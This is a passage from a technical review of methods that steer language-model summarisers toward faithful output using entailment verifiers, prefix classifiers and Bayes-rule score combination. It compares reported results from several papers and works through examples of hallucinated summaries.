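| She was under investigation for causing the death "by careless driving" | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The article supports the claim that Williams was at fault, since it quotes a police report that blamed her for violating the other driver's right of way. The claim that she is under investigation goes slightly further than the article, in which police confirm that they are investigating a fatal crash involving her. The article never mentions careless driving, and it quotes Williams's lawyer as saying that the authorities had issued no citations or traffic violations. Causing death by careless driving is an offence in British law, so BART may have picked up the phrase from other BBC stories, much as it filled in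 footballers' positions.

So nine of the ten steered summaries are at least close to what the article supports, and one contains a new hallucination. That summary came from the higher setting of α, which gave the verifier the most influence. The claim of fault was faithful to the June article, but police later announced that surveillance footage appeared to contradict it, and they closed the case without charges, according to NPR's *Police Reportedly Clear Venus Williams of Blame in Fatal Car Crash* (2017), published that December.

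### Sridhar and Visser's results

The full experiment's results are much less clear than this example's. The next table compares ordinary beam search with the version of the method designed for abstractive summaries. SummaC-Conv and SummaC-ZS are two variants of the SummaC metric, and QGQA compares answers to automatically generated questions. Higher scores are better on all four metrics.

| Metric | XSum: beam search | XSum: steered | CNN/DM: beam search | CNN/DM: steered |
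|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.524 | 0.439 |
| SummaC-ZS | −0.358 | −0.279 | 0.137 | 0.032 |
| FactCC | 0.248 | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.219 |
| QGQA | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.948 | 0.932 |

On XSum, only the two SummaC scores improved, and SummaC relies on an NLI model. On CNN/DM, all four scores fell, even in the version with the relevance threshold, which should suit CNN/DM better. That version did raise FactCC on XSum to 0.280.

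Sridhar and Visser suspect that the metrics favour ordinary beam search on CNN/DM because it produces slightly more extractive summaries. They offer human ratings as better evidence. Four annotators rated the faithfulness of summaries for 50 articles, half from each collection, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.37 for ordinary beam search and 3.48 for the steered version. FactEdit, which corrects finished summaries, averaged 3.32, and Pinocchio, the decoding method by King and colleagues that blocks apparently unsupported tokens, averaged 3.21.

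These ratings are inconclusive. Sridhar and Visser report a statistically significant advantage over FactEdit and Pinocchio but not over ordinary beam search, the most important comparison here. The averages also pool the two collections, so an improvement on the 25 XSum articles could hide a decline on the 25 from CNN/DM. The ratings therefore don't contradict the fall in the CNN/DM metrics.

A measure of variety among the summaries in the beam rose from 2.27 to 2.51 on XSum but fell from 1.75 to 1.01 on CNN/DM. Sridhar and Visser attribute the low CNN/DM score to extractive summaries needing little reranking during the search. Little reranking would explain a score close to that of ordinary beam search, but not one so far below it.

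### Lookahead without an entailment model

Wan and colleagues developed their version of lookahead from work by Lu and colleagues, who had used it to make generated texts meet explicit constraints, such as containing certain words. For each candidate token yₜ, the score is

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w × max h(y₁ … yₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the generator's log-probability for the prefix including the new token. In the second, h measures the faithfulness of a completion that adds l more tokens, and w is the weight on h. The maximum is taken over all the completions the generator produced for this prefix. The main experiments use only one, a greedy completion to the end of the summary, so the maximum has no effect.

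Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact for h. BS-Fact, the precision part of BERTScore, pairs each token of the summary with the most similar token of the source and averages the similarities. They chose it because it is quick to compute and correlates well with human judgement, but it doesn't test entailment. A summary that combines the article's words wrongly can still score well, and copying reliably raises the score. Their results therefore show what lookahead can do in general, but are only indirect evidence for steering with an entailment model.

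To save computation, they scored completions for only the five most probable tokens at each step. They tried values of w from 5 to 55 on a development set and compared them by the average of all the metrics, including similarity to the reference summaries, so that they would not optimize for faithfulness alone. They chose 25 for CNN/DM and 55 for XSum. Since 55 was the highest value they tried, a larger weight might have worked better on XSum.

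The next table gives the XSum results for BART-large with a beam width of 10. It leaves out BS-Fact, which would naturally rise when the search selects for it.

| Method | DAE errors (lower is better) | FactCC | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 63.5 | 23.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Beam search with ranking | 51.5 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 50.0 | 23.4 | 39.2 | 35.3 |
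| Beam search with both | 41.0 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Ranking does better on FactCC and QuestEval, but the composite score used for ranking includes both metrics. The DAE results show more clearly what steering adds. Even the best selection from ordinary beam search's ten candidates could not have brought DAE errors below 50.8%. Lookahead alone reached 50.0%, and ranking the candidates from a search with lookahead reached 41.0%. Steering therefore added summaries to the beam that passed DAE and that ordinary beam search had not found.

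On CNN/DM, lookahead also improved every faithfulness metric. DAE errors fell from 3.3% to 1.7%, and FactCC rose from 84.2 to 86.1. This suggests that lookahead itself did not cause the drop in CNN/DM scores in Sridhar and Visser's experiment. The two methods differ in their scorer, their generator, how they combine the scores and how they treat attention, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

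### What human raters found

Wan and colleagues also had crowd workers rate summaries of 200 articles from each collection. Three workers judged each summary, and the majority decided whether it had no factual error, a minor one or a major one. A major error was one that would require a newspaper to print a correction.

| Method | XSum: no error | XSum: major error | CNN/DM: no error |
|---|---|---|---|
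| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 55.0% | 81.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 43.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search with ranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 98.5% |

On XSum, lookahead raised the share of fully factual summaries by 13 percentage points over beam search, or 26 summaries out of 200. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference between lookahead and ranking could be. The workers agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even with lookahead, 43.5% of the XSum summaries contained an error.

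On CNN/DM, 98% of beam search's summaries were already free of errors, which left only four to improve. Lookahead reduced the number of summaries with errors by one. Human ratings on this collection therefore provide almost no evidence about whether steering works.

A summary can become more faithful by copying more of its source, and BS-Fact encourages copying. Wan and colleagues measured copying on the 200 XSum articles with MINT, which scores how much a summary rephrases its source. Compared with beam search, lookahead reduced the MINT score by 7% and raised the share of fully factual summaries by 30% in relative terms. Copying probably accounts for some of the improvement. When they steered by a mixture of BS-Fact (weighted 0.75) and MINT (0.25), the summaries became more abstractive again but slightly less faithful.

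When workers picked the most and least informative of five summaries, they favoured those from lookahead on both collections. Lookahead's score, the percentage of times workers picked it as best minus the percentage as worst, was 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DM, against 1.8 and 8.5 for beam search. Agreement among workers was low (0.32 and 0.22), so the size of the preference is uncertain, but the preference suggests that the lower ROUGE-L scores didn't reflect a loss of important content.

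### Penalising the prefix for its completion

Lookahead scores a prefix together with a provisional completion that the search may never produce. Harary and colleagues point out that when the verifier rejects a completed summary, the error may be in the prefix or only in the provisional completion. The search lowers the prefix's score either way, so it can drop a prefix that would have led to a faithful summary.

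In the goalkeeper example, suppose the greedy completion of "Former goalkeeper Nicky" has the right man but invents a club for him. The entailment probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the same as for the two wrong names. At α = 0.8, Jeremy then scores 0.14, Roy 0.10 and Nicky 0.07, and a beam of width 2 again drops the only correct name. The low entailment probability was right for the completed summary, but it penalized the name for an error in the club. If all three completions had invented the same club, the error would not have favored Jeremy and Roy, but all three entailment probabilities would have been low and the generator's probabilities would have determined the ranking.

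The risk is greatest early in the summary, when most of the scored text is provisional. If three tokens of a twenty-token sentence have been written, the completion supplies the other seventeen. In CNN/DM it may also supply several more sentences, and a mistake in any of them can lower the score of the first few words.

The Venus Williams summaries may be an example of this. The reference summary begins by saying that Williams "has been involved in" an accident, so a prefix ending in "has" can be completed faithfully. All five ordinary summaries continued it with "died". All ten steered summaries instead follow her name with "was" or "is", probably because the greedy completion of "has" falsely reported her death, though Sridhar and Visser don't give the intermediate scores that would confirm this.

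That case also shows the advantage of lookahead. "Tennis star Venus Williams has" contains no error, so a verifier that scored only the prefix would not penalize it. Completing the sentence exposes the error the generator is about to make. If the generator would almost certainly write "died" next, dropping the prefix early is sensible and frees a place in the beam for a better candidate.

This warning is useful to the extent that the search is likely to follow the greedy completion. Ordinary greedy decoding would follow it exactly. But a steered search runs the verifier again at every later step, so at the next step it could reject "died" and keep "been". The penalty on "has" does not account for this possible correction. Harary and colleagues suspect that noise of this kind is why lookahead improved faithfulness less than direct prefix scoring in their later comparison, but they did not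 count how often sound prefixes were penalized.

A possible remedy is to generate several completions and give the prefix the best score among them, as the maximum in Wan and colleagues' formula allows. A prefix would then lose points only if all its completions were poor. They tried this with greedy decoding as the main search, completing each prefix by beam search instead of greedily. On XSum, this raised DAE errors slightly, from 60.5% to 61.9%. They suspect that a good completion helps little if the main search, which is limited to the most probable tokens, never reaches it. They could not test this with beam search as the main search because it required too much computation.

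## Can an entailment model judge an unfinished summary directly?

With lookahead, a prefix's score depends on the particular completion the generator writes for it. Harary and colleagues avoid this by defining a task, PrefixNLI, in which a source entails a prefix if it would entail at least one sensible way of finishing it. They trained a small model, MiniTruePrefixes, to predict this from the prefix alone. It judges prefixes much better than standard entailment models do, but it still misses nearly half of the unfaithful prefixes taken from machine-written summaries.

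### A definition for fragments

Standard NLI has no clear rule for fragments. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023) point out that, on the usual notion of inference, nothing follows from an incomprehensible fragment, and that MultiNLI and the models trained on it do not reflect this. In summarisation the fragment is the hypothesis rather than the premise, but a standard model's training similarly doesn't establish how to score it.

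To make the new definition precise, let C(p) be the set of sensible complete texts that begin with the prefix p. Then

x entails p if x entails at least one text in C(p)

where x is the source document. "The bank will close its London office" passes if the article supports the ending "if the merger fails". "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" fails for an article about Nicky. The word "sensible" rules out endings such as "does not appear in this article", which would make the sentence about Jeremy true but which no summary would contain.

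Under this definition, every extension of a failed prefix also fails. Adding a token can only remove possible completions, so if q extends p, every text in C(q) is also in C(p). A search can therefore drop a failed prefix at once without losing any faithful summaries. A perfect verifier would also never reject a prefix that could still become a faithful summary, since C(p) would contain that summary. Lookahead doesn't guarantee this, because it also penalises errors in the provisional completion.

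However, C(p) also includes texts that the generator would almost never write, so, unlike lookahead, prefix scoring gives no warning of an upcoming error. A beam can fill up with prefixes that pass now but have no faithful continuation among the generator's likely next tokens.

### From one marked error to many labels

Harary and colleagues derived prefix labels from complete summaries instead of having people label each prefix. In these summaries, the first hallucinated span (a stretch of unsupported text) was known or could be worked out. They labeled a prefix as entailed if it ended before the span, and as not entailed if it ended at the span's last token or later. They left out prefixes that ended inside the span, because the marking doesn't show which token in the span makes the text unfaithful. If a summary was faithful, they labeled all its prefixes as entailed.

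One sentence in their training material comes from a summary of an article about the election of Pope Francis. It says that he "has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina" and adds that some feared the move would encourage nationalism. The marked span is "Pope of Argentina". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the sentence gives these labels:

| Newest token in the prefix | Number of prefixes | Label |
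|---|---|---|
| Pope, Francis, has, been, sworn, in, as, the, new | 9 | entailed |
| Pope, of | 2 | left out |
| Argentina | 1 | not entailed |
| the comma and everything after it | 11 | not entailed |

The prefix ending in "the new Pope" is still faithful, so the method discards a usable example here to avoid risking a wrong label. The last eleven prefixes are all negative examples because they contain the error, even if their newest words are harmless.

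These labels only approximate the definition. Suppose a summary says that the bank will close its London office and ends there, but in the article the closure depends on the merger. If the claim is marked as an error, the prefix gets a negative label, even though adding the condition would have made it faithful. A prefix can also be wrongly labeled as entailed. If a summary includes an invented transfer fee and only the amount is marked as an error, the prefix ending in "for a fee of" counts as entailed, even though no sensible ending would be faithful.

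People also disagree about where an error lies. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) describes span marking as subjective and cites an agreement of only 0.35 (Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement) for CLIFF, an earlier collection of summaries with marked errors. One CLIFF summary says that a post-mortem failed to establish how a man "got the illness". The man did have measles, but the examination was meant to find the cause of death, so the phrase is partly right and partly wrong. In PrefixNLI data, such a disagreement would move where the labels change from entailed to not entailed.

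### The two test sets

Harary and colleagues built two test sets from existing human-annotated collections. RAGTruthPrefixes uses machine-written summaries from RAGTruth, in which people marked the hallucinated words, and treats each sentence separately. SummEditsPrefixes uses SummEdits, which pairs a faithful summary with a version altered by a language model, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. Human annotators judged whether each altered version was still faithful. Harary and colleagues take the error to be everything between the two versions' shared beginning and shared ending.

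| | RAGTruthPrefixes | SummEditsPrefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful prefixes | 194,283 | 4,455 |
| Unfaithful prefixes | 16,395 | 4,455 |
| Source documents | 880 | 25 |
| Average length of the error, in tokens | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Average length of a prefix, in tokens | 14.7 | 27.6 |

SummEditsPrefixes has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful prefixes at every length, so a verifier can't score well just by labelling long prefixes unfaithful. But Cattan and colleagues note that the errors in SummEdits are very small and don't occur naturally. SummEditsPrefixes also covers only 25 articles, and neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so its 8,910 prefixes are far from independent. RAGTruthPrefixes is closer to what a verifier would process during a search, since it contains errors that language models made on their own.

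### Training in two stages

MiniTruePrefixes is based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The model processes text from left to right, so it can reuse the computation from one prefix when it scores the next.

In the first stage, Harary and colleagues trained the model on complete texts from ANLI and TrueTeacher, a collection of machine-written summaries that a language model labelled for consistency. They call the result MiniTrue. On the summarisation part of the TRUE benchmark, its average AUROC was 85.3, compared with 87.8 for the original eleven-billion-parameter TrueTeacher model. AUROC measures how often a verifier scores a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, so guessing would give 50.

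In the second stage, they trained MiniTrue further on labelled prefixes. They changed only its last layer and used a much lower learning rate to preserve what it had learned about entailment. Retraining all the layers gave worse results.

The prefixes in the second stage came from two sources, both relying on GPT-4. For the first, GPT-4 marked the earliest hallucinated span in TrueTeacher summaries labelled unfaithful. A verifier trained on these alone missed subtle errors. For example, one article reported that police had arrested three women on terror charges, only one of them for trying to join ISIS, but the verifier accepted a sentence that accused all three of trying to join.

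Harary and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write new summaries with a planted error and mark where it was. They used four prompts, each for a different kind of error:

- a plausible inference that the document doesn't state
- a change to a minor detail, such as a date or count
- an emotional or symbolic interpretation without direct support
- a false generalisation from several facts

In one of the resulting summaries, a 120-member parliament became a 170-member one. Any systematic mistakes in GPT-4's marking could carry over to the verifier, but both test sets are based on human annotations, which provide a separate check.

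### Accuracy on unfaithful prefixes

The main measure is F1 for unfaithful prefixes, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected prefixes that are really unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful prefixes that the verifier rejects. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Harary and colleagues report F1 for both classes but not precision or recall. The approximate values below follow from the two F1 scores and the numbers of prefixes. The last row shows the scores a verifier would get by rejecting everything.

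| Verifier | SummEdits: F1 | RAGTruth: F1 | RAGTruth: precision | RAGTruth: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 | 23% | 57% |
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 | 21% | 39% |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 | 43% | 53% |
| Reject everything | 66.7 | 14.4 | 8% | 100% |

The gap between 47.6 on RAGTruthPrefixes and 78.1 on SummEditsPrefixes is largely due to how rare unfaithful prefixes are in RAGTruthPrefixes. They make up about 8% of RAGTruthPrefixes and half of SummEditsPrefixes. On SummEditsPrefixes, MiniTruePrefixes rejects about 72% of the unfaithful prefixes and 12% of the faithful ones. At the same rates, on 1,000 prefixes of which 78 were unfaithful, it would correctly reject 56 and wrongly reject 111. Precision would then be about a third and F1 about 46, close to the actual 47.6.

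On RAGTruthPrefixes, MiniTruePrefixes wrongly rejects only about 6% of the faithful prefixes, compared with 16% for MiniCheck, and its recall is slightly lower. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from fewer false alarms. This is useful in a search because a false alarm can push the generator away from a sound summary.

With a false alarm rate of 6% per token, a faithful sentence of twenty tokens would set off at least one false alarm 71% of the time if mistakes at different tokens were independent. The real figure should be lower, because neighbouring prefixes are so similar that mistakes tend to cluster. If the verifier misses an error, it can still reject the prefix at a later token, since an unfaithful prefix stays unfaithful as it grows. By then, though, the faithful alternative may have left the beam.

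MiniCheck was trained on complete texts, so it's at a disadvantage in this test. Comparing MiniTruePrefixes with MiniTrue better isolates the effect of the second stage of training, because the models differ only in that stage. It raised F1 by 20.1 points on RAGTruthPrefixes and by 8.3 on SummEditsPrefixes. The errors planted by GPT-4 accounted for only 2.9 and 0.6 of those points. They may have helped more on RAGTruthPrefixes because Harary and colleagues chose the kinds of error after studying mistakes on its development set.

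In one example from Harary and colleagues, a man had enlisted in the US Army, but his enlistment ended before basic training. MiniTruePrefixes rejected the prefix "A US Army veteran has been arrested", while MiniTrue and MiniCheck accepted it. Harary and colleagues suggest that the other two failed because they were trained on full sentences. But this prefix already reads as a full sentence, so the example may be better evidence about subtle errors than about incomplete text.

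### Short prefixes

All verifiers have less text to judge early in a sentence. Harary and colleagues grouped prefixes by the fraction of the sentence they cover. In the earliest group, up to 32% of the sentence, MiniTruePrefixes had an F1 of 27.0 and MiniTrue only 4.9. Both improved as the prefixes grew longer. MiniTruePrefixes scored higher in every group, including complete sentences, so training on fragments did not make it worse at judging whole ones.

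Part of the improvement with length probably comes from the base rate again. Prefixes that end early in a sentence are less likely to contain an error, which lowers precision even if the verifier distinguishes the two classes equally well. F1 alone can't separate this effect from the lack of information in short prefixes.

In question answering, *DRIFT* (2026) trained a hallucination detector on complete answers to exam questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested it on partial answers. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, rose by only 4.9 points between the first 5% of an answer and the whole. The tasks differ, however, because a detector that predicts whether an answer will turn out wrong can use the difficulty of the question before the answer contains any error, whereas a PrefixNLI verifier should reject a prefix only if no continuation could make it faithful.

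### Why the verifier makes mistakes

Harary and colleagues examined 60 mistakes that MiniTruePrefixes made on RAGTruthPrefixes and assigned each to one main cause. Half were unfaithful prefixes it had accepted, and the rest were faithful ones it had rejected.

| Main cause | Unfaithful but accepted | Faithful but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix too short or ambiguous | 1 | 4 |
| Misled by similar or different wording | 10 | 4 |
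| Failure to draw an inference | 0 | 13 |
| World knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Plainly wrong, with no specific cause | 16 | 6 |
| Human label was wrong | 2 | 2 |

Only five of the 60 mistakes came from the prefix being incomplete. Most of the others are mistakes that entailment models also make when judging whole sentences. A third of the unfaithful prefixes that the verifier accepted shared words or structure with the source, and the same kind of overlap led Falke's models to accept a claim that a home "was built for inspection". The verifier most often rejected faithful prefixes because the source only implied the statement. Steering with this verifier may therefore discourage legitimate inferences as well as hallucinations.

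The sample is small, and incompleteness may have contributed to some of the 22 mistakes that have no specific explanation. Still, the results suggest that a better general entailment model would help more than further work on problems specific to fragments.

### Two earlier verifiers for partial text

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) and *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (Lango and Dušek, 2023) had already used classifiers to judge unfinished text. Both train the classifier to accept text up to a certain token and reject it from there on, much as PrefixNLI does. They differ in where the errors come from, how they search and what kind of text they generate.

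| | KCTS | Critic-driven decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training errors | endings sampled from a language model | random words and sentences, or likely next words from a language model |
| Search | tree search, 50 simulations per token | greedy decoding, checking the five most probable tokens |
| Generator | Flan-T5-XL | BART-base |
| Main tests | dialogue and CNN/DM summaries | sentences written from database facts |

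Choi and colleagues created errors for summarisation by cutting a reference summary at a random token and having Flan-T5-XL finish it. They raised the sampling temperature so that the model would choose unlikely words more often. They gave every token of the new ending a negative label, although some endings may begin faithfully. An automatic consistency score fell from 0.88 for the original summaries to 0.36 for the altered ones, which suggests that most of the new endings contain errors.

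Lango and Dušek trained their classifier, which they call a critic, on prefixes of human-written texts as positive examples. They compared five ways of making negative examples. The simplest replaces the last token with a random word from another text. The critics trained on errors from the fine-tuned generator helped least, even though these errors should be the most realistic.

One of their examples suggests why. The data list the ship A-Rosa Luna as 125,800 millimetres long, and the human-written text mentions its engine first. The generator's "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" becomes a negative example because it differs from that text, although the length is correct. A critic trained this way probably learns to reject valid alternatives. A random word makes a cruder negative example, but it's much more likely to be an actual error.

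### How KCTS searches

KCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. Before choosing each token, it explores possible continuations as a tree, and each simulation has four steps:

1. From the current prefix, follow the most promising branch to its end.
2. Extend that branch with the 50 tokens that the generator finds most probable.
3. Score the partial text with the classifier, without completing it.
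4. Pass the score back up the branch and update the average at every earlier token.

In the first step, the search picks the token with the highest value of

V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average classifier score found so far in the search tree below the token, P is the token's probability under the generator, n is the number of visits to the token, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant set to 3. The second term favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. After 50 simulations, KCTS adds the most visited token to the summary and repeats the search for the next one.

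To find out how much of the benefit came from the search, Choi and colleagues also used the same classifier in a simpler method, which reweights the generator's 50 most probable tokens at each step without searching further ahead. They ran both methods with an older kind of classifier too, one trained on randomly truncated texts. Each truncated text keeps the label of the whole text, so a fragment can be labeled negative even if it ends before the error. The table gives scores on CNN/DM from MFMA, an automatic measure of consistency with the article.

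| | Classifier trained on random cuts | Classifier trained to find the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Tree search | 71.3 | 85.4 |

Flan-T5-XL without steering scored 64.6. Better labels made a large difference on this measure, while tree search made almost none. The simpler method also scored slightly higher than tree search for consistency on UniEval, a second automatic evaluator (96.6 against 96.0).

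In the dialogue test, where the model has to reply using a given piece of knowledge, tree search did help. UniEval's score for agreement with that knowledge was 75.7 without steering, 87.9 with reweighting and 91.8 with tree search. But replies from tree search scored lower for naturalness than those from reweighting (62.3 vs. 70.3).

Choi and colleagues also tried steering only the start of each dialogue reply and letting the model generate the rest without steering. Steering the first five tokens raised the score from 75.7 to 85.9, more than half of the full improvement. Early choices apparently affect what the model writes later, although MiniTruePrefixes is also least accurate in the early part of a sentence.

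Human ratings for CNN/DM point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Average faithfulness on a 1-to-3 scale was 2.60 without steering, 2.90 for reweighting with the older classifier and 2.97 for KCTS. Three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated 50 examples, and their agreement was modest (0.44). The unsteered summaries came from nucleus sampling, which produced many more errors than beam search in Wan and colleagues' experiments, so the improvement over beam search would probably be smaller.

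Not every later tree search scores unfinished text. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) also guides a tree search with an NLI model, but it splits the generated answer into sentences and compares each one with the retrieved evidence. Its reward averages the best match for each sentence, much like Falke's formula, and heavily penalizes contradictions.

### How the critic performed

Lango and Dušek combine the two models by adding the critic's log-probability, multiplied by a weight λ, to the generator's. The critic was unreliable on the first few tokens, so they raised λ gradually:

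λᵢ = min(i/5, 1) × λ

The critic has a fifth of its full weight at the first token and its full weight from the fifth token on. This warm-up improved the output for almost every version of the critic. It's a simple way to handle the critic's weakness on short prefixes, but it gives the critic the least influence over the opening words.

Their main test was WebNLG, which pairs database facts with matching descriptions. Experts checked 100 outputs from each version for major hallucinations, meaning facts that the data did not support. The rate was 40% without the critic and 29% to 30% with the three best versions. The two versions trained on the fine-tuned generator's own errors reduced it only to 37%. With 100 examples, even the larger difference could be partly due to chance, though the automatic scores also improved.

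Lango and Dušek repeated the automatic evaluation with beam search of width 5. An NLI-based score for agreement with the data rose from 0.852 to 0.886 with the simplest critic. A critic also trained on examples with whole sentences replaced raised it to 0.898, but lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with the human-written descriptions, from 47.6 to 46.1. These results show that a prefix classifier can improve beam search, but not how much it would improve a summary, because short descriptions of a few database facts are easier to check than summaries of long articles.

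## How is the verifier's score combined with the language model's?

A verifier estimates whether the source supports a prefix, but a supported word can still be ungrammatical or irrelevant, so the search must combine the verifier's score with the generator's probability. Sridhar and Visser averaged the two. Several other methods multiply them, or add their logarithms, which gives the same ranking. Bayes' theorem justifies multiplying.

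### The rule from Bayes' theorem

Let c be the event that the finished summary is faithful. The aim is to choose each token with the probability it would have if the generator wrote only faithful summaries and was otherwise unchanged. Bayes' theorem gives this probability as

P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, c) = P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) × P(c | y₁ … yₜ, x) / P(c | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The first factor is the generator's ordinary probability for the token yₜ. The second is the chance that the summary will turn out faithful if it continues with that token. The denominator is the chance of a faithful summary before the choice of token. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the rule becomes

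P(token | faithful) ∝ P(token) × P(faithful | extended prefix)

In the goalkeeper example, the source supports only the name "Nicky". Suppose a verifier gives "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" a probability of 0.1, "Roy" 0.2 and "Nicky" 0.9. The last column shows the products rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Next token | Generator | Verifier | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 20% |
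| Roy | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 24% |
| Nicky | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 55% |

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this rule in a general method for controlling text, which it applies to properties such as topic, formality and rhyme, but not to faithfulness. At each step, the method multiplies the probability of each of the generator's 200 most probable tokens by a classifier's score, then rescales the results. The classifier learns from every prefix of a text, labeled with the complete text's label, so it predicts whether the complete text will have the desired property, as the formula requires.

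One test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line of ten syllables in the right metre and rhyme. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the program could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. Steering raised the share of correct lines from zero to 44%.

Lango and Dušek derived their critic's rule in the same way, with c meaning that the text matches the data. But a prefix verifier estimates something slightly different from the second factor. In PrefixNLI, a prefix passes if some sensible completion would be faithful, even one that the generator is unlikely to produce. The critic likewise scores the text so far on the assumption that the rest will also match the data.

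A PrefixNLI verifier should therefore accept "Tennis star Venus Williams has", even though all five of BART's ordinary summaries continued it with "died". Using the verifier's score in the formula is reasonable only if the search can avoid errors like "died" at the step where they would occur.

Many methods also give the verifier a weight. Lango and Dušek call theirs λ and set it to 0.25 for descriptions of database facts and to 1 for dialogue. With a weight of 0.25, the scores in the example would be 0.28 for Jeremy, 0.20 for Roy and 0.15 for Nicky, so the wrong name would still score highest. Yang and Klein don't use a weight, and they point out that any value other than 1 departs from Bayes' theorem. A weight can still help in practice, because a verifier's probabilities may be consistently too extreme or too moderate.

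### Comparing different prefixes

In greedy decoding, all candidates extend the same prefix. In beam search they extend several prefixes, and the denominator in the first formula differs from one prefix to another. Applying Bayes' theorem to the whole prefix avoids this problem:

P(y₁ … yₜ | x, c) ∝ P(y₁ … yₜ | x) × P(c | y₁ … yₜ, x)

The missing denominator, P(c | x), depends only on the document, so it is the same for every prefix in the beam.

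A year before FUDGE, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, had used a beam score of this form:

score = log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + α × log D(x, y₁ … yₜ)

With α = 1, this matches the formula above, except that D is a discriminator rather than an entailment model. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a human wrote the summary so far. Scialom and colleagues trained it on prefixes of human-written and machine-generated summaries. At each step, the search finds the ten most probable extended prefixes, scores them with the discriminator and keeps the best B.

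The discriminator's newest score replaces its earlier ones, so an error counts once, however long the prefix grows. In a running total such as Sridhar and Visser's, the same error lowers the score again at every later token. The running total therefore gives the verifier more influence than Bayes' theorem would, and that influence increases as more text follows the error.

Discriminative Adversarial Search made summaries more like human ones. On CNN/DM, the generator's summaries were on average 40 tokens longer than the references. The search reduced this gap to 17 tokens after Scialom and colleagues had retrained the discriminator on the search's own output. They did not measure faithfulness, and similarity to human summaries is a poor measure of it. For example, the journalists' summaries in XSum always give a first name, so a discriminator trained on them might favour a summary with an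 invented one.

Their tests also show that too large a weight can lower BLEU, which measures overlap with the human summaries. BLEU was 27.7 without the discriminator, 28.4 at α = 1 and 24.3 at α = 5. Scialom and colleagues suggest that at α = 5 the search selects tokens so improbable under the generator that the ten candidates at later steps include no useful continuation.

### The PrefixNLI penalty

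Harary and colleagues lower the scores of tokens that the verifier classifies as unsupported and leave the others unchanged. They use a beam width of 3.

1. For every prefix in the beam, take the generator's most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. With Llama generators, stop at 20 tokens even if the total is lower.
2. Exclude all other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity.
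3. Use MiniTruePrefixes to calculate p, the probability that the source entails the prefix extended by each remaining token.
4. If p is below 0.5, add λ × log(p / (1 − p)) to the token's logit, with λ = 5. Otherwise leave the logit as it is.
5. Keep the three extended prefixes with the highest total of adjusted log-probabilities.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the source supports the prefix. Its logarithm is 0 at p = 0.5 and negative below that, so the penalty starts at zero and grows as p falls. Adding the penalty to a token's logit multiplies the token's probability relative to the other candidates by (p / (1 − p))⁵.

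In the goalkeeper example, the three names have a total probability of 0.95, and Jeremy and Roy alone reach only 0.80. All three names are therefore candidates, and the remaining tokens are not. With the same verifier scores as before, the penalty gives this result:

| Next token | Generator | p | Added to the logit | Share after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 0.50 | 0.1 | −10.99 | 0.006% |
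| Roy | 0.30 | 0.2 | −6.93 | 0.2% |
| Nicky | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 | 99.8% |

Nicky's lead is much larger than under the plain Bayes rule, where its share was 55%. At λ = 5, the penalty nearly rules out tokens with a low p. A token with p = 0.2 keeps about 1/1,000 of its relative probability, and one with p = 0.1 keeps about 1/60,000.

The penalty is milder when the verifier's score p is closer to 0.5, which gives some protection against false alarms. At p = 0.4, a token keeps 13% of its score. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives 0.4 to a correct token that the generator rates at 0.80, while an unpenalised rival has 0.10. The correct token's score falls to 0.105, so it still narrowly wins. It would have lost if the verifier had given it 0.3.

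Harary and colleagues chose λ by trying the odd numbers from 1 to 15 on 500 CNN/DM development articles, and 5 gave the most faithful summaries. They set lower limits on the number of candidates for OLMo generators, 10 for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one.

Harary and colleagues also tried the rule without the cut-off at 0.5, so that it raised the logits of well-supported tokens as well as lowering those of unsupported ones. The summaries became visibly worse and their ROUGE scores fell. They concluded that boosting supported tokens interferes with the generator's ability to write good text. If the penalty has already removed the unsupported alternatives, a supported token can be selected without a boost.

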